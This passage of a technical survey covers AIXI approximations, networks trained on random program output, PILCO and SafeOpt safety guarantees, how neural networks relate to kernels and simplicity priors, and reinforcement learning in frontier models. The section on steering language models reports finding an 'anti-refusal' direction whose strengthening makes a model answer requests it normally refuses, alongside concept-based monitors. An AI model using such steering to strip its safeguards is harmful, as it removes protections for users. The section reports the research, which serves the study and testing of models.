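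This is Solomonoff's mixture with trees in place of programs, so dominance still holds within the smaller class. If a tree with eight contexts describes the source, the total regret over 100,000 bits is at most about 77 bits. This guarantee doesn't cover sources outside the class. For example, a short program can print one 1, one 0, two 1s, two 0s, three 1s and so on. Once the runs are longer than $D$, the context at the end of a run is the same as just before it, so no tree can predict when the run will stop.

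*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) uses a version of UCT, a search method from game-playing programs, for planning. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, samples possible futures from its model and takes more samples of actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The agent starts by acting almost entirely at random and gradually stops doing so, whereas AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward.

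One test game is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. A win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. An agent that answers the repeated rock with paper and otherwise plays at random averages 0.1 points a round. The best strategy is to answer the repeated rock with paper and otherwise play scissors, which averages 0.25. Scissors loses to a random move a third of the time, but the agent then wins the next round with paper. To find this strategy, the agent has to learn the opponent's habit and plan a round ahead.

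Without being told the rules, MC-AIXI-CTW learned this game and also a three-card version of poker, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, and several small mazes. With enough experience and computing time, its play was optimal or close to it.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. At each step it received 16 bits indicating where there were adjacent walls, whether ghosts or food were in its line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food in sight. Its play remained well short of optimal.

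One program learned all these games, which supports the claim in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". However, the program's designers chose the planning horizon and context length for each game, whereas a universal prior needs no set context length. Kim and Lee list default settings of a 32-bit context and a four-step horizon for rock-paper-scissors, and 96 bits and 12 steps for a small grid. A round of rock-paper-scissors takes at least six bits to record, so the agent could take account of about five rounds.

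Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI-CTW, is a computable version of AIQI that predicts its future rewards with context trees. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, the poker game and a 4×4 grid, with eight random seeds each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time.

The conditions were not equal, though. To save time, Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps but ran AIQI-CTW for 100,000. On the grid, they limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 40 sampled futures per move, although there are 16.8 million possible sequences of 12 moves. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

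AIQI-CTW also ran outside the conditions of its theorem. In rock-paper-scissors, it rounded the total reward to nine levels, which is so few that the theorem's margin of error is above 1 for any discount factor. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about this experiment.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, but sampling from it is simple in principle. One feeds random bits to a universal machine and records the output. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks to predict such output. Some programs run for ever, so they had to set limits on running time $s$, program length $L$ and output length $n$. The networks' target is then a computable prior:

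$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\mathrm{length}(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*}2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

Here $U^s(p)$ is what program $p$ has printed after $s$ steps. The experiments limited programs to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 printed symbols. As all three limits grow, this prior approaches $M$.

The programs were written in a minimal language whose seven instructions move along a tape, change the number at the current position, jump or print. Any string of instructions is a valid program, but most do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore changed the probabilities of the instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They prove that the prior stays universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program keeps a positive probability. Changing the probabilities amounts to choosing a different universal machine.

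The experiments used five kinds of network in three sizes, each trained on 64 million sequences. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, has access to all earlier symbols at once. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. The other three were a simpler recurrent network and two variants of it, one with an added stack and one with an added tape.

The test on data from random context trees was the most informative, because context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for such data. The largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close, while the plain recurrent and tape networks did worst. The largest transformer also did best, by a clear margin, when trained on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

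Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's loss on the output of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on it, based on the length of the program that produced each sequence after removing redundant instructions. Larger networks had lower losses, and all the networks had losses below the bound. This doesn't show that they came close to the ideal. If eight different 30-bit programs print the same string, their combined weight is $2^{-27}$, so the ideal predictor's loss is at most 27 bits. A network with a loss of 29 bits would be below the 30-bit bound but still worse than the ideal.

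The networks were trained only on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Li and Teng assume in their guarantees for approximate predictors that training and test sequences are equally long, and they name longer sequences as an open problem.

Networks trained only on program output did better than random guessing on the other two kinds of data. The transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, though the gain in accuracy was small, and the LSTMs transferred best to the context trees. Theory gives little reason to expect better transfer, because Li and Teng's bound on the extra error from switching universal machines grows quickly with the number of bits needed to translate between them. If $c$ bits are enough, the bound is of the order of $c+4^c\eta$, where $\eta$ is again the excess loss in training. At 20 bits, $4^c$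 is about a trillion. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their machine doesn't necessarily give a high probability to tasks that matter to people, whereas human text is full of such tasks.

According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, the ideal way to learn from such data is to keep a prior over possible universal machines, but this method is as uncomputable as the original Solomonoff induction.

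The experiment shows that networks can learn an exact Bayesian mixture over context trees and many patterns that short, fast programs produce, but not that any network has become a universal predictor. A trained network is computable, so by Putnam's argument it never learns some computable sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee universality, and Sterkenburg questions whether the ideal is a useful target.

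*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that a low prediction loss does not show that a network weights hypotheses by program length, because it can also achieve one by learning statistical regularities. The context-tree test partly avoids this objection because the network's predictions could be compared with the exact mixture's.

Later work uses random programs mainly as a source of training data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on random computations could predict six simple datasets it had not been trained on, and that larger models did better. Further training on real-world data then converged faster and generalised better than it did without this pre-training. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes programs for a similar minimal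 machine, and a learner trains on the bytes they print. Such data can be useful even if the network is far from Solomonoff's ideal.

### Gaussian processes that control machines

PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, learns to control a machine in a few repeated steps:

1. Run the machine for a few seconds, at first with random actions, and record what happens.
2. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts how the machine's state changes after each action.
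3. Use it to predict where the current policy would lead, with the uncertainty at each step.
4. Adjust the policy to lower the expected cost under these predictions, then run the machine again.

PILCO learned from 17.5 seconds of experience to swing up and balance a pole hanging from a real cart, with no built-in knowledge of the physics. Earlier methods that also had no built-in knowledge needed at least ten times as much experience on this task. In simulation, PILCO learned to balance a double pendulum with 60 to 90 seconds of experience and to ride a unicycle with 20 to 30 seconds.

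PILCO's uncertainty estimates make this speed possible. A planner that relies on a single fitted model can choose actions that appear to work only because the model is wrong. PILCO averages over all the dynamics that remain plausible under its Gaussian process, so such actions score worse.

These tasks are small enough for exact Gaussian processes. Ten measurements a second for 17.5 seconds gives only 175 data points, and four numbers describe the state of a cart and pole. PILCO still has to approximate its predictions over several steps, because their exact distribution has no simple formula. After each step, it replaces that distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and variance. Zhou and colleagues point out that a normal distribution fits poorly when nonlinear dynamics produce several separate peaks. For example, a nearly upright pole may fall left or right, but the normal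 distribution is highest between those two outcomes. PILCO also has no safety guarantee, and its first actions are random.

SafeOpt is meant for machines that random actions could damage. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* describes trials in which SafeOpt tuned a flying robot's controller, starting from a safe setting that performed poorly. It found better settings quickly and without human intervention. But as Fiedler and colleagues note, these trials used the fixed multiplier of 2, so the safety proof doesn't cover them. Successful flights can't replace the proof, since even 30 safe flights in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% per flight at the 95% confidence level.

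### Testing SafeOpt's guarantee

Fiedler and colleagues tested a fixed multiplier of 2 on 100 artificial functions, each with a known norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy readings and calculated a range of two standard deviations either side of the Gaussian process's prediction. On average, the function left this range at some point in 27% of the datasets, though the rate varied widely between functions. The theorem's multiplier is never smaller than the norm, so a multiplier of 2 was at most a fifth of what the proof requires.

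They then ran several versions of SafeOpt on functions of the same kind, 10,000 times per function with 20 trials in each run. Performance is how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold toward the function's highest value, as a share of the full distance.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
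| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm overstated as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Fiedler and colleagues set the allowed failure rate of Real-β-SafeOpt, their version with the valid formula, to 1%. This guarantee should hold for each function separately. When the norm was set too low, an average of 0.86% of runs were unsafe, but on the worst function the figure was more than 13%. When the norm was set too high, the trials stayed safe but most runs could not explore. Unsafe trials also occurred when the kernel's length-scale was four times too long, so a correct norm is not enough if the kernel is wrong.

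LoSBO, which relies on limits on slope and noise, had no unsafe trials. Its proof already implied this, because the researchers calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%. The experiment's new finding is that LoSBO's safety rule didn't reduce performance. The table doesn't show what would happen if an engineer underestimated the slope. The test functions also had only one input. LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best setting it can safely reach.

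LoSBO searches a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three inputs, so Fiedler and colleagues also developed LoS-GP-UCB, a version without a grid. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) mention ongoing work on tuning a controller for cars.

Other researchers try to estimate the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from data with a statistical guarantee. The researchers tested their algorithm in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than earlier methods. As with any bound on the norm, the guarantee needs some prior knowledge of the function. Fiedler and colleagues also object to estimating slope limits during a search, because the measurements used for the estimate must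 already be safe. The same objection applies to norms. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) is a more recent attempt to estimate the norm.

### What each version gave up

| Version | What it gave up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Patterns that need a longer memory, and exact planning | A regret guarantee for context trees, and one program for many games |
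| Networks trained on program output | Explicit weights for hypotheses, and programs that run for long | Near-ideal prediction where researchers could check it, without a general guarantee |
| PILCO | Exact uncertainty over several steps | Very fast learning on small machines |
| SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 | The condition for its safety proof | Trials that are usually safe |
| LoSBO | The proof that it finds the best safely reachable setting | A safety proof that depends on limits on slope and noise |

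AIXI and Solomonoff induction were attractive because they cover every computable environment or source. No program can do that, so the useful measure of progress is how many patterns a program can learn with a given amount of computation. SafeOpt's main attraction was a proof of safety, but its users gave that up by choosing a smaller multiplier than the proof requires, because the valid one made the algorithm too cautious to be useful. With LoSBO, engineers can recover such a proof by starting from quantities they understand, though so far only for problems with a few adjustable settings.

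## How closely neural networks resemble kernels, Gaussian processes and simplicity priors

The theorems about kernels and Gaussian processes would be much more useful if they also described neural networks. They do describe two kinds of infinitely wide network, but they describe the networks in use less accurately, because those have a finite width and learn which aspects of their input matter.

### A random wide network is a Gaussian process

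Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$$

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a simple function $\phi$. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Before training, the weights $w_j$ and $a_j$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one.

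At any one input, the output is a sum of $m$ independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as $m$ grows. The outputs at several inputs approach a joint normal distribution in the same way, which is what defines a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the average product of a unit's responses to two inputs:

$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\,]$$

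With ReLU activations and inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on the angle between the two inputs. The correlation between the outputs is 0.61 at 60°, 0.32 at 90° and 0 at 180°. So if a random network outputs 1 for one input, its expected output for an input at right angles to the first is 0.32.

Radford Neal published this result in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. In 2018 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks by applying the same argument layer by layer.

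By this result, a network's design defines a prior over functions. If someone drew many random networks and discarded those that didn't fit the training data, then in the limit of infinite width the predictions of the rest would follow the Gaussian process posterior, which has an exact formula. Nobody trains networks this way, because almost every random network would fail to fit even a modest dataset.

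### Training a very wide network is kernel regression

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Arthur Jacot and colleagues worked out in 2018 what this does to a very wide network. With squared error and very small steps, the output at an input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}$$

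The second sum runs over all the network's weights $\theta_p$, and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when changing the same weights moves the outputs at both inputs in the same direction, so correcting an error at one input also moves the output at the other.

The equation holds for a network of any width. $\Theta$ normally changes as the weights do, but in a very wide network it hardly changes. If the network above has a million hidden units, each weight needs to move by only about a thousandth of its typical size to change the output by 1, because the effects of these small changes add up. The hidden units then respond to inputs almost as they did before training. In the limit of infinite width, $\Theta$ stays fixed throughout training and is the same whatever the random starting weights were.

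A fixed $\Theta$ makes the equation linear, so it has an exact solution. The errors on the training data split into separate patterns, and each shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If two patterns have rates of 1 and 0.01, by time 5 training has removed 99% of the first error and only 5% of the second. After long training, the network makes the same predictions as kernel regression with $\Theta$ and no penalty for roughness, apart from a known correction for its random starting outputs.

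These limits explain some puzzling behaviour of large networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) points out that kernels and Gaussian processes, like large networks, can memorise random labels and yet predict well on real data. Theorists can calculate a kernel's error on new data, which is low when the patterns the kernel learns fastest match the true function. The calculation doesn't explain why kernels derived from networks so often match real data.

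### Where the match breaks

A network in the tangent-kernel limit can't learn new features, the patterns its hidden units respond to. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) tests how much this matters by comparing two networks trained to recognise whether people in photographs wear glasses. The first layer of one network stayed frozen at its random starting weights, while every layer of the other was trained. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new photographs. Its first layer had come to respond mainly to the pixels where glasses appear.

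Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported in 2019 that an exact tangent kernel was about six percentage points less accurate than the corresponding trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. But the tangent kernel did better when Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared methods on 121 classification tasks with data in tables, averaging 82.7% accuracy against 79.4% for neural networks.

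The gap is much larger when an answer depends on a few inputs in combination. In a sparse parity task, each example has 50 inputs that are either positive or negative, and the label is the sign of the product of a few of them, which the learner has to identify. If the rule uses four inputs, there are 230,300 possible rules, and the labels from any two of them are uncorrelated.

A kernel method's prediction is always a weighted sum of $n$ fixed functions, one for each training example. Averaged over $N$ possible uncorrelated rules, such sums can account for at most $n/N$ of the variation in the labels, whatever the kernel. A kernel designed for the four inputs that determine one rule would do well, but only on that rule.

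In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained feature-learning kernel machines on three versions of the task. The machines learned all three and identified the relevant inputs. The last column gives the limit for a fixed kernel with the same amount of data.

| Inputs in the rule | Possible rules | Training examples | Most a fixed kernel could explain, on average |
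|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 | 41% |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 26% |
| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 | 22% |

### Kernels that learn features

The machines in this experiment are a reply from kernel researchers to the charge that kernels can't learn features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Science* in 2024, call them recursive feature machines. They work in rounds:

1. Fit an ordinary kernel regression $f$ to the data.
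2. At each training example, calculate how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each input.
3. Combine these responses in a matrix $M$, the average gradient outer product.
4. Use $M$ to measure distances between examples in the next round, so that influential inputs count for more.

The matrix is

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

where $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists the responses at example $i$. Suppose an estate agent's records include each house's floor area and door number. If the fitted price rises by 3 units for each unit of floor area and ignores the door number, $M$ has a 9 for floor area and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, two houses with the same floor area count as identical even if their door numbers are far apart.

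Recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy on the 121 tasks, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning. They took 40 minutes, while the neural networks took five hours on the same computer. *xRFM* (2025) adapts the method to larger tables of data.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also conjecture that neural networks learn features in this way. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, they propose that $W^{\top}W$ is proportional to the same kind of matrix, calculated from the network's own responses. In networks trained on the 121 tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?*, one of the researchers says the mechanism explains "at least some" of the selective attention in neural networks.

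Boix-Adsera and colleagues call the conjecture an educated guess and construct a case where it fails. They trained a small network on artificial data in which nearly all examples were identical. The similarity between the two matrices, which would be 1 if the conjecture held exactly, was below 0.07. A formula they derived as an alternative scored 0.994. Its proof starts from the fact that training with a penalty on large weights stops when the penalty's effect on the weights balances the data's effect.

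That formula is proved for the end of training, and it matched the weights poorly for most of the time before that. It also contains the trained network's responses, so an engineer can't use it to predict which features a network will learn. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) still describes what features networks learn, and how, as an open question. Its theory covers two-layer networks with small starting weights, in which the error alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops.

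More has been proved about the feature machines. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that the first fit can reveal the relevant directions in the input even when it captures only the simplest part of the function. The next round amplifies those directions. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a linear version of the machine, the learned matrix stays close to the one that unlimited data would give. The error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ dimensions and $n$ examples, so four times as much data halves it.

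These results assume idealised data, such as independent inputs with no preferred direction. The machines learn only features of the raw input, which correspond to a network's first layer. They also lag behind neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies them to address this.

### Reading and steering language models

Feature machines can also help people inspect a network that is too large to analyse directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs, which it did with 91% accuracy. The matrix $M$ showed that the network relied mostly on the eyes. To check this, they replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips. Accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, compared with 27 points when they replaced the eyes.

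*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies the method to language models. In an example described in MIT News, in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers give a model 100 prompts about conspiracy theories and 100 unrelated ones. They record the model's internal numbers as it processes each prompt, and train a feature machine to tell the two groups apart. The direction in which $M$ is largest represents the concept. Adding a multiple of this direction to the internal numbers makes the model's answers sound more like a conspiracy theorist's, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

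The researchers looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and famous people. They also found a representation of "anti-refusal". When they strengthened it, the model answered requests it would normally refuse, so the method can remove safeguards as well as test them.

To monitor a model, they train a predictor on these representations of concepts. They report that such predictors detect hallucinations (false statements by the model) and toxic text more accurately than models that judge the text directly. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the kernel machine and how much from looking inside the model.

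In later work, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracts concepts with feature machines and with four simpler methods, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) adjusts the steering to the context. None of this gives a guarantee about the language model, because a detector that works on today's prompts may fail if the model represents the same concept differently in an unfamiliar situation.

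### A measured preference for simple functions

Feature learning doesn't explain why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all. Mingard and colleagues looked for the answer in the prior that a network's design creates. They studied functions that give a yes or no for seven binary inputs. Seven binary inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) functions.

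They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded which function each draw produced. To measure a function's complexity $K(f)$, they used a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated stretches. The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity:

$$P(f)\;\lesssim\;2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

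How fast this probability falls matters because there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has probability $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity gets the same total probability. If the probability falls only like $2^{-0.8K}$, functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50, and the learner gives most of its probability to complicated functions that fit the data.

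Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity in networks with tanh units by making the random starting weights larger. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with small starting weights generalised much better. With large starting weights, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak for the networks to generalise well. When the true function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest.

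This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and saw performance change. They also used Bayes' rule to predict how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is 0.1% for a 10% error rate and 64 examples. Multiplying this probability by the prior gave good predictions.

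On this task, an exact Gaussian process calculation for infinite width also closely matched the small trained networks. For photographs, Mingard and colleagues had to use a different measure of complexity and couldn't calculate all the terms in Bayes' rule, but larger starting weights again favoured complex functions and increased errors. They expect feature learning to be an important reason networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

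### Is it Solomonoff's preference?

A probability that falls like $2^{-K}$ resembles Solomonoff's prior, and Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring the connection. Sterkenburg doubts that the connection will explain much, because any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives more likely things shorter descriptions, so every learner is biased towards what is simple in some code. Mingard and colleagues found that the code for these networks resembles a popular compression method. Sterkenburg considers this finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees the networks' simplicity bias as one particular bias whose strengths and weaknesses researchers still have to work out.

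Mingard and colleagues can answer that other measures of complexity gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on Lempel–Ziv. Most codes would not have matched the networks at all. But the functions in the experiment are only 128 bits long, so the choice of universal machine can reorder their Kolmogorov complexities almost arbitrarily, and no experiment of this size can single out a universal prior.

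Sparse parity shows how far apart the two preferences can be. Specifying which four of the 50 inputs matter takes only 18 bits. Each wrong rule has a 1/2 chance of fitting each new example, so after 30 examples a learner that tried all 230,300 rules would almost certainly have eliminated all but the right one. The feature machines, which imitate how networks learn, were trained on 50,000 examples.

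Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the inventors of the spectral mixture kernel, argued in 2025 that deep learning is less mysterious than people think. In Wilson's view, a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions should generalise well, and standard theory already explains why. One standard result says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new cases}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

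Here $K$ is the length in bits of the trained model's description, and $n$ is the number of training examples. If a network compresses to a million bits and was trained on 100 million examples, its error rate on new cases is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. The bound holds for any code fixed before the data is seen, so it doesn't require a universal machine. It assumes that the examples are independent and that new cases come from the same source.

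Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect Solomonoff's prior $M$ to statistical models with adjustable parameters, which can include the weights of a network. For $n$ independent observations $X^n$, they prove that

$$-\ln M(X^n)\;\le\;n\,L_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n+O(1)$$

$L_n(w_0)$ is the average log loss of the best parameter setting. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures the model's effective size. It is half the number of parameters in ordinary models, but can be much smaller when many settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. With a million observations and 1,000 parameters, the term $\lambda\ln n$ is about 10,000 bits for an ordinary model, where $\lambda$ is 500, and about 1,000 bits for a model where $\lambda$ is 50.

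Troiani and Murfet prove the bound by writing a program that chooses parameters by repeatedly dividing their range into smaller cells and then generates data from them. The probability that this program produces a given string is within a factor of 5.2 of the model's probability for that string, averaged over all parameter settings. The program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, so the bound follows by dominance.

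The theorem therefore shows that Solomonoff's predictor does nearly as well as any such model. It doesn't show that the network does nearly as well as Solomonoff's predictor, because $M$ might assign the data a far higher probability than the network does. The theorem also applies to an average over all parameter settings, while gradient descent finds only one.

### Which guarantees carry over

Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite work showing that the tangent kernel calculated at the end of training performs as well as the network. A trained network can therefore behave much like a kernel method, but nobody knows which kernel until training is over, which limits most of the guarantees from earlier sections.

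| Guarantee | Does it hold for networks in use? |
|---|---|
| A formula for the predictions before training | Only in the infinite-width limits |
| An exact posterior variance | Only in the limit, for random networks that fit the data |
| SafeOpt's safety proof | No, because it needs a fixed kernel and a known limit on the function's norm |
| Solomonoff's bound on total error | No, because every network misses some computable sequence |
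| Safety proofs for cautious Bayesian agents | No, because nobody has shown that networks keep weight on untested disasters |
| The bound based on compressed size | Yes, for new cases from the same source |

Feature learning is a particular problem for safety proofs because it can make a learner more confident where it should be less confident. Suppose a machine has always run between 18 and 22 degrees, and temperature has made no difference within that range. A recursive feature machine may then give temperature no weight in its distances. A Gaussian process using the resulting kernel would calculate the same uncertainty at 90 degrees as at 20. With a fixed kernel that includes temperature, the uncertainty at 90 degrees would be wide, and SafeOpt would not test that temperature.

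## What reinforcement learning does in frontier models

Few of the theorems in the earlier sections cover networks that learn their own features, so most evidence about reinforcement learning in frontier models comes from training runs and tests. Researchers have used this evidence to study how much reinforcement learning adds to what a pretrained model can do, and whether it produces systems that pursue reward, as AIXI does by definition.

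### How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the same problem $x$, and the training software moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

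$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y_i$, $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which the probability rises fastest. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the factor $r_i-\bar r$ is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every factor is zero and the weights don't change.

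The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer. At once in a million attempts, about one group in 60,000 does. Pretraining comes first because a network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof.

Developers now use far more computing for reinforcement learning than they did two years ago. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning used about 5% as much processor time as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as much for Beam, released in October 2026. Its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of processor time, because much of that time goes into generating attempts. Lambert also reproduces estimates that post-training, including reinforcement learning,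 grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning raises scores, but in 2025 researchers began to dispute whether it teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability that it solves the problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

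Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at problem A but eliminates its rare successes on problem B:

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems in total.

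Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models, the same networks before reinforcement learning, overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also gave a high probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote, which suggests that reinforcement learning had selected reasoning the base models could already produce. Distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve.

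With enough attempts, a model can also guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition test, excluding one ambiguous case, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples were small, but lucky guesses do not explain the result on these problems.

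Two replies appeared within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues had another model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its starting model on recent competition problems at every number of attempts they tried. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that its starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics tests the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems than before.

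*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the same conclusion when training uses a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the problems a model practises on. The update formula shows why this could work. A problem the model solves once in a million attempts almost never produces a reward. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 1 in 100, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer, and the model can start to learn from the hard problem directly.

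The distinction between new and existing abilities is also less clear in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would usually fail even if given 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the task 37% of the time. For practical purposes the model has gained an ability, even though it could already do each step.

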